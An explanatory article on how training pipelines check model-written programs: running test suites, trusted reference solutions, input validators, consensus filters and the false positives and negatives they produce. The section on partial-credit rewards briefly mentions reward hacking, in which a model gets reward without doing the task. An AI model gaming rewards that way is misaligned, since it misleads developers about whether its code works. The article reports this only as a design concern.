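# Using test cases to verify model-generated code for training data

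## Checking generated programs by running them

Much of the training that makes language models better at programming uses programs that models wrote. These programs may be wrong, so developers run each one on a set of inputs, compare its output with answers they trust, and use it for training only if every answer matches. Programming contests judge human entries in much the same way. The method is common in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training for correct code as established.

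Most evaluations of the method use contest problems, which are self-contained and specify the exact format of input and output. Code inside real software projects is harder to check with tests.

### From problem statement to verdict

A contest problem consists of a prose statement, a format for input and output, limits on the size of the input, and usually an example or two. In one standard problem, the program is given n integers, with n from 1 to 100,000, and must print the largest sum of one or more neighbouring numbers. For the list 2, −5, 4, −1, 3, the answer is 6, the sum of 4, −1 and 3.

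The pipeline gives the statement to a model and samples several responses. Each response should contain a candidate program, a model-written program whose correctness is still open. The training run in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes 16 attempts at each problem. Responses often mix code with other text, so a script has to cut the program out; in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, the script takes the last Python code block. Suppose that one candidate for the block problem looks like this:

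```python
n = int(input())
a = list(map(int, input().split()))
best = 0
current = 0
for x in a:
    current = max(x, current + x)
    best = max(best, current)
print(best)
```

The program goes through the list once. The variable `current` holds the largest sum of a block that ends at the present number, and `best` holds the largest sum so far. The method is sound and fast, but the program starts `best` at 0 instead of at the first number of the list. If every number is negative, the program wrongly prints 0, because every block has a negative sum. If at least one number is zero or positive, the right answer is at least 0 and the program finds it. This mistake is easy to make because a common version of the exercise also allows the empty block, which makes 0 the correct start.

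The next step is to get test inputs. Contest sites have their own, but outsiders can rarely get all of them. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the site Codeforces does not show test cases in full beyond roughly 400 characters. Many pipelines therefore make new inputs. In *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes ten small inputs directly and then writes input generators, which are programs that produce more inputs. The same model writes an input validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys every constraint in the problem statement. For the block problem, an empty list and a list of 100,001 numbers are both invalid. The model calls cost 23 US cents per problem on average.

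To get the expected output for each input, the pipeline runs a reference solution on it and records the result. A reference solution is a program that the developers trust to be correct, typically one that a human contestant wrote and a contest site accepted. An input and its expected output form a test case, and all the test cases for one problem form its test suite. Chambon and colleagues ask their model only for input generators, never for expected outputs, so that the answers come from human code rather than another model's guess. They sample ten generators per problem and draw 15 inputs from each, which gives up to 150 new test cases. Both groups run several human solutions and apply a consensus filter, which keeps a test case only if enough of the solutions give the same output.

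The candidate now runs on every input in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine, under limits on time and memory. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) sets the time limit at three times the running time of the reference solution, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30. The limits matter because contests require efficient programs. At n = 100,000, a program that adds up every possible block separately would have about five billion blocks to consider. Its outputs would be right, but it would exceed the problem's time or memory limit on large inputs. A 10-second minimum gives slow programs plenty of time compared with the two-second limit in the sample problem that Li and colleagues print. Limits can also be too tight. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), tests whose limits suit a fast language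 such as C++ can be impossible to pass in Python.

Running the programs takes a lot of computing. Judging the 2,048 candidate programs in one training step of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* takes about seven minutes on 384 processor cores. Slow judging can also limit which problems are used. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) excluded about a fifth of 4,000 problems with reliable tests because judging a program on them consistently took more than 300 seconds.

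The last step is to compare the candidate's output with the expected output. Usually the two texts have to match, but about a quarter of the problems that He and colleagues collected need a checker instead, which is a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. Some problems require a function rather than a whole program, and their tests are assertions about what the function returns.

The verdict is usually all or nothing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, write it as a formula. For a candidate C and a test suite T with inputs I₁, …, Iₘ and expected outputs O₁, …, Oₘ,

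R(C, T) = 1 if C prints Oᵢ on input Iᵢ for every i from 1 to m, and R(C, T) = 0 otherwise.

They state the formula for an "assumed ideal test suite". Real pipelines put in the suite they have, and for the faulty candidate above the result depends entirely on which lists that suite contains:

| Input list | Expected output | Candidate's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −5, 4, −1, 3 | 6 | 6 | passes |
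| −3, −1, −4 | −1 | 0 | fails |

A thousand test cases like the first would let the program through. One like the second is enough to reject it.

### Two uses of a verdict

Developers use the verdict as a filter or as a reward. In rejection sampling, which uses it as a filter, they sample several programs per problem, often from a stronger "teacher" model, and fine-tune a model (train it further on selected examples) only on the programs that pass. In *Marathoner* (2026), the teacher attempted 53,000 tasks through each of three agent programs, and about a quarter of the attempts per agent program (13,000 to 14,200) passed all the tests. In *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026), where the tasks were changes to existing software projects, 4,889 of 5,704 solutions (86%) passed. Both shares depend on the teacher and the difficulty of the tasks, so they don't measure how good the filter is, but they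 show how much material a filter can discard. The 200,000 verified samples in *X-Coder* (2026) took 1.6 million candidate solutions and about 24 million sandbox runs, or about 15 per candidate.

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training on contest problems with this reward raised the share that the Beam model reliably solved from about 10% to about 70%, where "solved" presumably means that its programs passed the same tests. Reinforcement learning requires a score, whereas a developer can fine-tune on unfiltered programs and accept some bad ones. If a wrong program is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to write similar programs in the next round, whereas a bad example that gets through a filter stays in a fixed dataset.

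Some developers give partial credit, because a reward of 0 for almost every attempt gives the model little to learn from. *X-Coder* multiplies the share of tests passed by five and gives −2 for code that does not compile. *RefineRL* (2026) counts the tests passed before the first failure and squares their share of the total. If only the last of 100 tests has an all-negative list, the faulty block program would get 4.95 out of 5 under *X-Coder*'s rule, 0.98 out of 1 under *RefineRL*'s, and 0 under the strict rule. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* keeps the strict rule to avoid "reward hacking", in which a model gets reward without doing the task.

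### Why a pass is not a proof

A test suite checks a program's behaviour on only finitely many inputs. A program that stored the expected outputs in a table and printed nonsense for every other input would still pass. Testing every possible input would take too long. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The block problem has far more possible inputs than the multiplier, since there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ lists of exactly 100 numbers alone, even if each number is −1, 0 or 1.

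Passing a test suite is still evidence that a program is correct, but its strength depends more on which inputs the suite contains than on how many. If each number in a random list is as likely to be negative as not, about one in a million lists of 20 numbers will be all negative. Passing tests on a thousand of these random lists therefore gives almost no information about the bug in the candidate above.

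A formal proof covers every input. A verifier program accepts a candidate only after deriving, by logic, that it meets a formal specification of what it must do. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models against such verifiers. However, each task needs a formal specification, which a contest problem in prose does not supply, and the model has to write parts of the proof along with the code.

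### Four outcomes

"Positive" here means "passes", whatever the truth about the program. That gives four cases:

| | Passes every test | Fails at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | true positive | false negative |
| Wrong program | false positive | true negative |

The faulty block program is a false positive for any suite without an all-negative list. For a given set of programs, a suite's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that pass, its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong programs that fail, and its precision is the share of passing programs that are correct.

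Precision depends on the share of candidates that are correct as well as on the tests. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 20 are correct, and the suite passes 19 of the correct ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. Its TPR is 95% and its TNR is 90%, but precision is 19 out of 27, or 70%. If 80 of the programs were correct and both rates stayed the same, precision would be 97%. The same tests therefore leave a larger share of wrong programs in the training set when a weak model attempts hard problems.

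The literature uses "false positive rate" in two senses. Li and colleagues inspected programs that had passed and measured the share that were wrong, which is one minus precision. Chambon and colleagues start from programs known to be wrong and measure the share that pass, which is one minus TNR. In the example with 20 correct programs, the same test suite has a false positive rate of 30% in the first sense and 10% in the second.

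Computing any of these rates requires knowing which programs are correct. To find out, He and colleagues submitted model-written programs to Codeforces and, for the contest site AtCoder, ran them on official tests that had become available. Submitting programs to a contest site is much too slow to provide rewards during training. The site's verdict also depends on a test suite, though one that contest organisers wrote with care, so "correct" in many of these measurements means "accepted by the official judge".

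### The argument for keeping a passing program

The case for training on a program because it passed rests on six premises.

1. The reference solution is right and the test inputs are valid. If the reference for the block problem also started at 0, the suite would expect 0 for the list −3, −1, −4. It would pass the faulty candidate and fail every correct one.
2. Trusted solutions agree on the expected output. When they differ, the input may be invalid or one of the solutions may be wrong after all. The problem may also simply have several right answers.
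3. The comparison accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one. The block problem has a single right number for each list. If it asked for the block itself, the list 1, −1, 1 would have three right answers, and a plain text match would accept only one of them.
4. The tests expose wrong programs. For the block problem they need an all-negative list, and also a very long list to catch slow programs.
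5. The tests check everything that matters in a training example. They run only the code, while fine-tuning may use the whole response. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) gives the case of a 6,945-token response that contained a correct program and then ran on into unrelated code about Android permissions. It passed.
6. Correct examples train better models. This is a claim about learning, and only training runs can settle it.

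If the first four premises hold, a program that passes its tests is correct. The fifth is needed to conclude that a correct program is a good training example, and the sixth to conclude that good examples produce a better model. The premises don't have to hold in every case, because a filter that lets some wrong programs through can still produce a better training set than no filter. The filter's usefulness depends on how often each premise fails and whether the failures admit wrong programs or reject correct ones.

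## Reference solutions and valid test inputs

Making an input for the block problem takes a few lines of code, but the right answer for a list of 100,000 numbers is harder to get because nobody will work it out by hand. Software testers call this the oracle problem, after the "test oracle", a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, credits Howden with introducing the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a later passage that the testing site DevelopSense quotes, Howden said that oracles could include tables, hand-calculated values and informal descriptions of requirements.

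### How a reference answers the oracle problem

Barr and colleagues group oracles by where their information comes from. A specified oracle compares behaviour with a formal specification. A derived oracle takes its answers from something that already exists, such as an earlier version of the program. An implicit oracle detects only faults that are obvious whatever the task, such as crashes. If none of these is available, a person has to judge the output. The survey also defines an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which is always right but which nobody has except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if it accepts only behaviour that the ground truth accepts, so an unsound one leads to false positives. It is complete if it accepts all behaviour that the ground truth accepts, so an incomplete one leads to false negatives.

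A reference solution is a derived oracle. One trusted program can supply the expected outputs for any number of inputs with almost no extra effort, but bugs in the program can make those outputs wrong.

A pipeline could instead have a language model work out the expected outputs from the task description, but measured results are weak. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) took tests that expose 36 real Java bugs, deleted the assertions and had two old models, GPT-4o mini and StarCoder, write new ones. Between 40% and 54% of the new tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code, depending on how much of the code the models were given. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a model wrote expected outputs from a specification for inputs known to trigger the faults, yet the resulting tests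 caught at most about 30% of them. The researchers had kept only the harder faults, so the figure would be higher for ordinary ones.

### What the trust rests on

People usually trust a reference solution to a contest problem because it passed the contest site's hidden tests. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often those tests let a wrong program through, using 20,375 accepted C++ submissions to 106 AtCoder problems. Five coding agents each received a problem statement and one human solution, and wrote hard tests without seeing the official tests or the submissions under audit. At least 906 of the accepted submissions, or 4.4%, were wrong on a valid input. People checked 203 of the findings by hand and overturned none. A pipeline that picked references at random from these submissions would therefore get a wrong one, on average, at least once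 in about 23 picks.

Other contests have the same weakness. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes two submissions that received full marks on the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) but failed on new inputs. One gave a wrong answer. The other solved the problem but then ran an unnecessary loop that takes 40 billion steps on one input. Used as a reference solution, that program would give correct answers on small inputs but run out of time on some of the largest.

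An accepted program with a fault can serve as a reference for a long time without doing harm. Suppose the contest's own suite for the block problem contains no all-negative list, so the site accepts the program that starts `best` at 0 and a pipeline picks it as the reference. Its outputs are correct on inputs like the contest's own. But if someone improves the input generator so that it produces an all-negative list, the reference gives the wrong expected output. Under the all-or-nothing rule, every correct program then fails because of that one test case, even if all the others are good. The site tested the submission only on its own inputs, so a pipeline that searches for harder inputs relies on the reference where nobody has checked it. Running several references can reveal the fault, as long as they don't share it.

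The people who write a benchmark's tasks often write the reference solutions too, so the correctness of the references depends on how careful those people were. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python tasks, has a handwritten reference for each task and fewer than ten tests per task on average. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) wrote their own solution to every task and compared its outputs with the reference's on many generated inputs. They found 18 defective references, 11% of the total. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were only slow. The first 15, about 9% of all the references, could produce a wrong expected output.

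One of the faulty references checks whether a date is valid. For the months with 30 days, it rejects a date under the condition `month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition holds for any month if the day is above 30, and the program rejects valid dates such as 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's original tests exposed this error.

Liu and colleagues rewrote all the references for their extended version, HumanEval+, but in the set-up of *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), one of them and one reference from the similar MBPP+ fail their own tests. An audit in *CodeAssay* (2026) found seven references that failed or contradicted their tests. Running a reference on its own tests is an easy check, but it works only if the expected outputs came from another source. If the pipeline recorded them from the reference, the reference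 will normally pass whether it is right or wrong.

A recorded output can also go out of date. In *SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark of scientific programming, the expected outputs of five subproblems changed only because the same reference code gives different values in newer software. A pipeline that stores old outputs and runs candidates in a new environment could reject correct programs.

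The strongest references come with a proof. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, provide 1,006 contest problems with Rust programs that the contest sites accept and that the verifier Verus has proved to meet a formal specification. The proof is only as reliable as the specification, which people or models have to write. To test the specifications, the researchers paired valid inputs with wrong outputs and found 60 incomplete specifications that accepted such pairs. In one problem, the program has to return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if it is absent. The specification did not require positions to be non-negative or −1, so it accepted the answer −9, −8.

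A program can therefore have a valid proof and still be wrong if the specification is faulty, although here the site's acceptance is a second, independent reason to trust the program. Other formal benchmarks have had more errors. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) flagged 80 references in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems for verified code, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. Verified references are also available for only some problems. VeriContest leaves out tasks that need floating-point numbers or certain data structures, as well as tasks that an agent and then a human expert could not verify within about 20 minutes each.

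### Tests that inherit faults from code

Many tools generate a program's tests from its code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how well such tests detect faults when the code is wrong. They had five language models write ten solutions to each task in three benchmarks, including HumanEval+. For each task, they excluded solutions that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests and kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest. The models then wrote tests from the task description, the faulty code or both. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution.

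Tests written from the description alone did best with every model. Adding the faulty code lowered detection by about 13 percentage points on average. When the models were shown the code, also giving them the description made almost no difference, which suggests they relied mainly on the code. The researchers also simulated an ordinary coding session, in which the model writes the faulty program and then tests it in the same conversation. Those tests found about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description in a fresh conversation. Asking the model to reason step by step before writing the tests did not remove the effect.

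The most likely explanation for the gap is that tests written from faulty code reach the fault and then assert its output as correct. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example of a model doing this. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the other tests, but detected it more frequently. Neither the number of tests nor the share of code lines they ran, which was above 90% in nearly every case, explains the gap.

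In large software projects too, tests that a model writes for faulty code can enforce the fault. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, put artificial faults into 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, choosing faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for each faulty change and revised them until they passed, for up to six rounds. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the resulting tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The revision step makes this worse, because a test that reveals the fault fails on the faulty code, and the model then revises it to pass. Training tasks that use a merged patch as the reference carry the same risk.

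A pipeline that records a reference solution's outputs as the expected results is more likely than any of these tools to carry the code's bugs into the tests. A model that reads faulty code may still detect the error and write the correct assertion, but a recorded output always repeats what the reference did.

### Correct programs on invalid inputs

Even a perfect reference gives a meaningless answer if the input breaks the rules of the problem. The block problem promises that n is at least 1. A generator that picks n = 0 produces an empty list, which has no largest block sum, and correct programs then do whatever their code happens to do:

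| Program | Result on an empty list |
|---|---|
| Correct; starts `best` at the first number | crashes |
| Correct; starts `best` at minus infinity | prints −inf |
| Correct; reads into an array of zeros and starts at its first entry | prints 0 |
| Faulty candidate; starts `best` at 0 | prints 0 |

If the program with the array is the reference, the expected output is 0. The faulty candidate passes this test, and two of the correct programs fail it.

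*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses topological sorting as its example. The input is a set of points with arrows between them, and the program must list the points so that every arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one. In a valid input, the arrows never form a cycle. If they do, say from A to B, from B to C and back to A, no such list exists, and two methods that are correct on every valid input can give different outputs. One standard method repeatedly takes a point with no incoming arrows, so it finds none and prints nothing. Another follows the arrows as far as they go and prints A, B, C, ignoring the arrow from C to A.

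People make such mistakes too. On Codeforces, contestants can try to break each other's programs with their own inputs. *Codehacks* (2025) collects about a million of these attempts, and 15.4% of the inputs broke the problem's rules. Wang and colleagues note that even at the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest, one problem had an incorrect test case.

Searches for hard test cases are especially likely to produce invalid inputs, because many hard cases lie at the edge of what the problem statement allows. In their AtCoder audit, Xie and colleagues confirmed 906 submissions as wrong and set aside another 1,094 that had failed only on invalid inputs. If they had not checked the inputs, over half of the submissions they reported as wrong would have been reported without valid evidence.

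### How input validators work

For HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues wrote the input rules by hand, as assertions such as `assert n > 0`, for 83 of the 164 tasks. Training sets have thousands of problems, so pipelines usually have a language model write the validators. A validator for the block problem could be as short as this:

```python
def valid(text):
    lines = text.splitlines()
    n = int(lines[0])
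    a = list(map(int, lines[1].split()))
    return 1 <= n <= 100000 and len(a) == n
```

Wang and colleagues give the model the problem statement and tell it to list every constraint on the input before it writes any code. The list covers number ranges, the input format, and structural rules such as "no cycles". The model then writes a program that checks each constraint and, if one fails, reports which constraint failed and, where possible, on which line.

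The pipeline next tests the validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement. These inputs are valid, so a validator that rejects one must contain a mistake. When this happens, the pipeline sends the sample and the validator's output back to the model, which corrects the validator. The pipeline handles compilation errors, crashes and timeouts the same way.

The finished validator then checks the inputs that the generator produces. If a generator for the block problem sometimes produces n = 0, the validator reports that the first number is below its lower limit. The model that wrote the generator uses this message to revise the program and runs it again, repeating the process until every input passes. Because the message identifies the error, the model can fix the generator, whereas a pipeline that only deleted invalid inputs would keep a generator that continues to produce them.

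Sample inputs can expose a validator that is too strict, but not one that is too lenient. If the model forgot the condition `1 <= n` in the code above, the validator would still accept every sample, but it would also accept the empty list. Wang and colleagues say they have no automatic way to catch constraints the model overlooks, and that a small number of invalid inputs get through as a result.

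The validator they print as a demonstration has this kind of gap. Its problem asks for the fewest colours needed for a map and allows at most 35 maps per input, but the validator never counts the maps. An input with thousands of maps would pass, and a correct program could then exceed the time limit. The problem also forbids countries from overlapping. The validator checks only for corners of one country strictly inside another and for borders that cross, so it accepts two countries with identical borders, which overlap completely. Here the model included a check for the constraint, but the check is incomplete, and valid samples cannot reveal that either.

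Developers have tried several ways to avoid lenient validators. In their instructions to the model, He and colleagues warn it to watch for "It's guaranteed that...", which often introduces a constraint in the middle of the prose. They also show it the reference program, which may help it understand the problem but could lead it to build the program's own assumptions into the validator. Xie and colleagues had their AtCoder validators written from the problem statement alone, and used a validator only if it accepted every official input and rejected an empty one. The official inputs are a much better test of whether a validator is too strict than a few samples are, but a single empty input is a weak test of whether it is too lenient.

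In *AutoCode* (2025), a model writes 10 valid inputs and 30 that are invalid by a small margin, then writes three validators, and the pipeline keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. This should catch coding mistakes and some forgotten constraints. It won't help if the model misreads the problem statement the same way each time, because then it won't write the invalid input that would expose the mistake. *rStar-Coder* (2025) has the same risk because GPT-4o writes both the generator and the validator for each problem.

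VeriContest avoids invalid test inputs by using generators proven to produce only inputs that meet a problem's formal input rules. Human experts have reviewed these rules. Few training problems come with such formal rules.

### How many existing tests are invalid

Wang and colleagues used their validators to audit CodeContests, the training set that Li and colleagues released with AlphaCode. Most of its tests came from mutation, which makes new inputs by changing existing ones at random. Mutation doesn't check the constraints, so it can produce invalid inputs. In the block problem, for example, it might change n from 5 to 6 without adding a sixth number. Only 0.79 million of the 1.18 million generated tests (67.1%) passed the validators.

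The 67.1% figure depends on validators written by models, which can wrongly accept or reject tests. Some validators miss constraints and accept invalid tests, so the true share of valid tests is lower. But the printed validator also rejects a line with an extra space at the end, which most programs can read, so some of the rejected tests are probably harmless. Neither kind of error is likely to account for the third of the dataset that was rejected. Wang and colleagues name invalid tests as one of two main reasons why the test suites for thousands of CodeContests problems reject nearly every correct program.

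## When solutions give different outputs

Trusted solutions can give different outputs when the input is invalid, as the correct programs for the block problem did on the empty list. In that case, the pipeline should drop the input. They can also give different outputs on a valid input because one of the solutions is wrong. The pipeline should then drop that solution and keep the input, which is probably a good test because it made a trusted program fail.

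### Causes of disagreement

The block problem and small variations on it can produce all the common causes:

| Cause | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid input | The list is empty | An input validator rejects it |
| Several right answers | The problem asks where the block is, and the list is 1, −1, 1 | A checker accepts all the outputs |
| Wrong reference | One program starts `best` at 0, and every number is negative | Trying every block of a short list shows which program is right |
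| Random or undefined behaviour | A C++ program never gives `best` a starting value | A second run, or a different compiler, changes the program's output |
| Overflow | The sum exceeds about 2.1 billion, the limit of a 32-bit integer | The disagreement disappears with larger integers |
| Rounding | The numbers are decimals, and programs add them in different orders | The outputs differ only in the last digits |

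The pattern of disagreement also helps identify its cause. If one of eight solutions differs from the rest, it is probably wrong. A split on most inputs, including small ones, suggests that the problem has several right answers rather than an overflow bug, which would appear only when the numbers get large.

Some faults are harder to recognise than the table suggests. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, studied 27 programs that students had written for the same missile-defence task. In one program, a function could finish without setting its result, so it returned whatever was already in memory. That value was often acceptable, and the fault caused only 607 failures in a million tests. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic,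 but with limited precision they can give opposite answers in borderline cases. Allowing small differences in the output would not help, because the output was yes or no.

Finding out why solutions disagree takes extra runs and sometimes human review, so pipelines often discard the test. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, keep an input only if a large share of the reference solutions give the same output for it. They note that discarded inputs often involve problems with several right answers or programs wrongly labelled as correct.

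### Consensus among trusted solutions

For AlphaCode's training set, Li and colleagues ran 30 correct solutions on each mutated input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. A wrong expected output can get through this strict consensus filter only if all 30 solutions make the same mistake. They stopped generating tests for a problem when it had 200 new ones or had used ten hours of processor time.

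However, a single faulty solution can cause the filter to discard a good test. In the AtCoder audit by Xie and colleagues, 4.4% of accepted submissions were wrong on some valid input. If a problem's accepted solutions are wrong at that rate, a random set of 30 has about a 74% chance of including at least one faulty program. The filter then drops every input that exposes the fault, so candidates with the same fault are more likely to pass.

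Unanimous agreement is also weak evidence that an input is valid. Every correct solution to the block problem would give the same answer for a list of 100,001 numbers, even though the limit is 100,000. Wang and colleagues audited generated tests that had all passed the 30-solution filter, and their validators rejected about a third of them.

He and colleagues require far less agreement. They collect up to eight human-written references per problem, starting with the most reliable sources, and run each on every input. If two of them give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the pipeline accepts the pair and uses their matching outputs as the expected outputs. If no pair agrees that often, the problem gets no tests. Of 32,500 problems, 5.9% failed because the filter removed all the outputs, and another 6.6% failed because every supposedly correct program was wrong.

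This rule still works if several references are faulty, but it gives the pipeline more chances to accept a wrong pair, because eight programs form 28 pairs and only one pair has to agree on enough inputs. Two references for the block problem that both start `best` at 0 give the same output on every input, so the pipeline can accept them and their wrong outputs for all-negative lists. Pairing a faulty program with a correct one does less damage. If 1% of the lists are all negative, the two programs agree on the other 99%, which is enough for the pipeline to accept the pair. The labels it keeps are right, but it loses the only lists that would have exposed the fault.

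These filters work worst on problems with several right answers. Suppose the block problem asks for the block's position, a list has two equally good blocks, and half of all correct programs report the earlier one. The chance that 30 correct programs all report the same block is about one in 500 million. The AlphaCode rule would therefore remove almost every input with such a tie, and the suite would no longer test how a program handles ties. For topological sorting, the filter would keep mainly inputs where the arrows force a single order.

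The two-program rule has the opposite problem if it compares outputs as plain text. If eight programs each report one of two right answers, at least four report the same one, so the pipeline easily finds a pair that agrees. It then keeps the test with that answer as the only expected output, and correct programs that report the other one fail. He and colleagues avoid this by having a model write a checker for each problem that it decides needs one. The filter uses the same checker to compare the reference programs' outputs, so two different right answers count as agreement.

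### Agreement without a reference

Problems invented by a model have no accepted solutions. For *rStar-Coder*, researchers at Microsoft had GPT-4o write about 1.57 million new problems, each based on an expert-written problem and its solution. They then checked expected outputs and solutions at the same time, using a method they call mutual verification.

For each problem, the pipeline samples 16 solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and runs them on at least 50 inputs of different sizes. If enough solutions match each other's outputs on every input, the pipeline accepts those outputs as the expected outputs and those solutions as correct.

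A problem passed if at least 60% of its solutions, or 10 out of 16, gave the same outputs. For problems based on Codeforces problems with a difficulty rating above 1,600, the researchers lowered the threshold to 40%, or 7 out of 16, because the higher one would have removed too many hard problems. Seven is not a majority, so two groups with different outputs could both meet the lower threshold. About 381,000 problems, 24% of the total, passed. The rest include problems that are impossible or too hard for QwQ-32B, which the researchers wanted to remove. They probably also include sound problems with several right answers, since correct solutions to those can give different outputs.

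To measure accuracy, the researchers took 64 expert-written problems with reference solutions and 3,150 test inputs. They labelled each input with the majority output of QwQ-32B's solutions, and 96.8% of the labels matched the reference solution's output. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7% of the outputs were right. The gap is large enough to show that running programs is more accurate than asking GPT-4o for answers, though part of it may come from QwQ-32B being better at such problems, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

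The 96.8% is harder to apply to the finished dataset:

- Experts wrote all 64 problems, so the statements were probably clear, and QwQ-32B may have seen some of them in training. Invented problems can be ambiguous or impossible.
- The check took a majority vote on each input separately, whereas the pipeline requires agreement on all inputs and discards problems with too little of it. The labels that survive this stricter rule could be more accurate than the check suggests.
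- The figure covers all 64 problems together and gives no separate result for hard problems, where the threshold is lowest.
- Errors on one problem are likely to have a common cause, so 3,150 inputs are much weaker evidence than 3,150 separate problems would be. The sample has about 49 inputs per problem and about 100 wrong labels. Two completely mislabelled problems could account for nearly all of them, but the wrong labels could also be spread over every problem in the sample.

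The distribution of wrong labels across problems matters because a program must pass every test to be accepted. If all the wrong labels are in two of the 64 problems, the other 62 test suites have no errors, but if every problem has one or two, every suite rejects every correct program.

*X-Coder* uses a related method called dual verification. It runs several solutions, which can come from different models, on each input and takes the most common output as the expected output, however small its share. Expected outputs for different inputs can therefore come from different groups of solutions, and there may be no program that passes the whole suite.

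A second step picks one solution per problem for fine-tuning. The pipeline splits the tests at random into two halves. It scores each solution by the tests it passes in the first half, giving tests with larger input files up to four times the weight of those with small ones. It keeps the top-scoring solution only if that solution also does best on the second half, and otherwise discards the problem. This check can catch a solution that won by luck, but not a mistake that most of the solutions share, because the same vote produced the labels in both halves.

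In *X-Coder*, voting among eight solutions produced the right output 94.7% of the time on 500 existing problems with 20 known tests each. The paper also reports a 7.85% error rate for the chosen solutions, but this is the share of tests they failed. Of the chosen solutions, 15% failed at least one test, nearly twice the reported rate. *X-Coder*'s reinforcement learning gives partial credit, which limits the harm from wrong labels. If one label in 20 is wrong, a correct program loses a twentieth of its reward instead of all of it.

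### Slow programs as references

Even when a model cannot write an efficient solution, it can often write a brute-force one that tries every possibility. For the block problem, a brute-force program is far too slow for 100,000 numbers, but it can handle a list of ten, which has only 55 blocks.

He et al. tried this for problems without human references, building on an earlier method called ALGO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote ten input generators for small edge cases and a brute-force program that supplied the expected outputs. To catch slow candidates, it also wrote a generator for one input of maximum size. This test has no expected output, so a candidate passes by printing anything within the time limit.

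In one example, two rows of cards contain wildcards that can each become one of seven letters, and the program must decide whether the rows can be made to match. The model's brute-force program tried every combination of letters, which is far too slow for long rows, but its outputs for short rows were all correct.

The researchers compared the brute-force method with AceCoder on 165 AtCoder problems, with 50 candidate programs for each. In AceCoder, a model writes 20 complete tests, and the pipeline deletes those that a second model's solution fails. This is in effect a consensus filter with a single voter, so it deletes good tests when the second model's solution is wrong. The brute-force method had a false positive rate (presumably the share of wrong programs that passed) of 17.7%, compared with 32.5% for AceCoder. Its false negative rate was also lower, at 2.2% compared with 2.6%.

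The remaining false positives are unsurprising, since the suite has only ten tests with known answers and all of them are small. A fast program for the block problem that uses 32-bit integers could pass those tests and still print a wrong sum on the largest test, where the value isn't checked. To get expected outputs for large inputs, a pipeline could check several fast programs against the brute-force program on small inputs, then take the most common output among those that match.

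Brute force helps settle disagreements because it works differently from the fast programs and is unlikely to contain the same algorithmic mistake. However, it doesn't protect against misreading the problem. If the model wrongly allows an empty block, its brute-force program will also print 0 for an all-negative list.

### Whether wrong programs diverge

Mutual verification assumes that correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can fail in many ways. Li and colleagues suggested this after they grouped AlphaCode's programs by their outputs and found it best to pick from the largest groups first. *rStar-Coder* relies on the same reasoning. If most solutions agree on 50 varied inputs, they are unlikely to have all made the same mistakes.

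Agreement between programs is the strongest evidence that they are correct when there are many possible outputs. Two programs that make unrelated mistakes in a sum will rarely print the same wrong number. If the answer is yes or no, however, two programs that are both wrong on an input always agree. Requiring agreement on 50 inputs helps, because two faulty programs then match only if they are wrong on exactly the same inputs.

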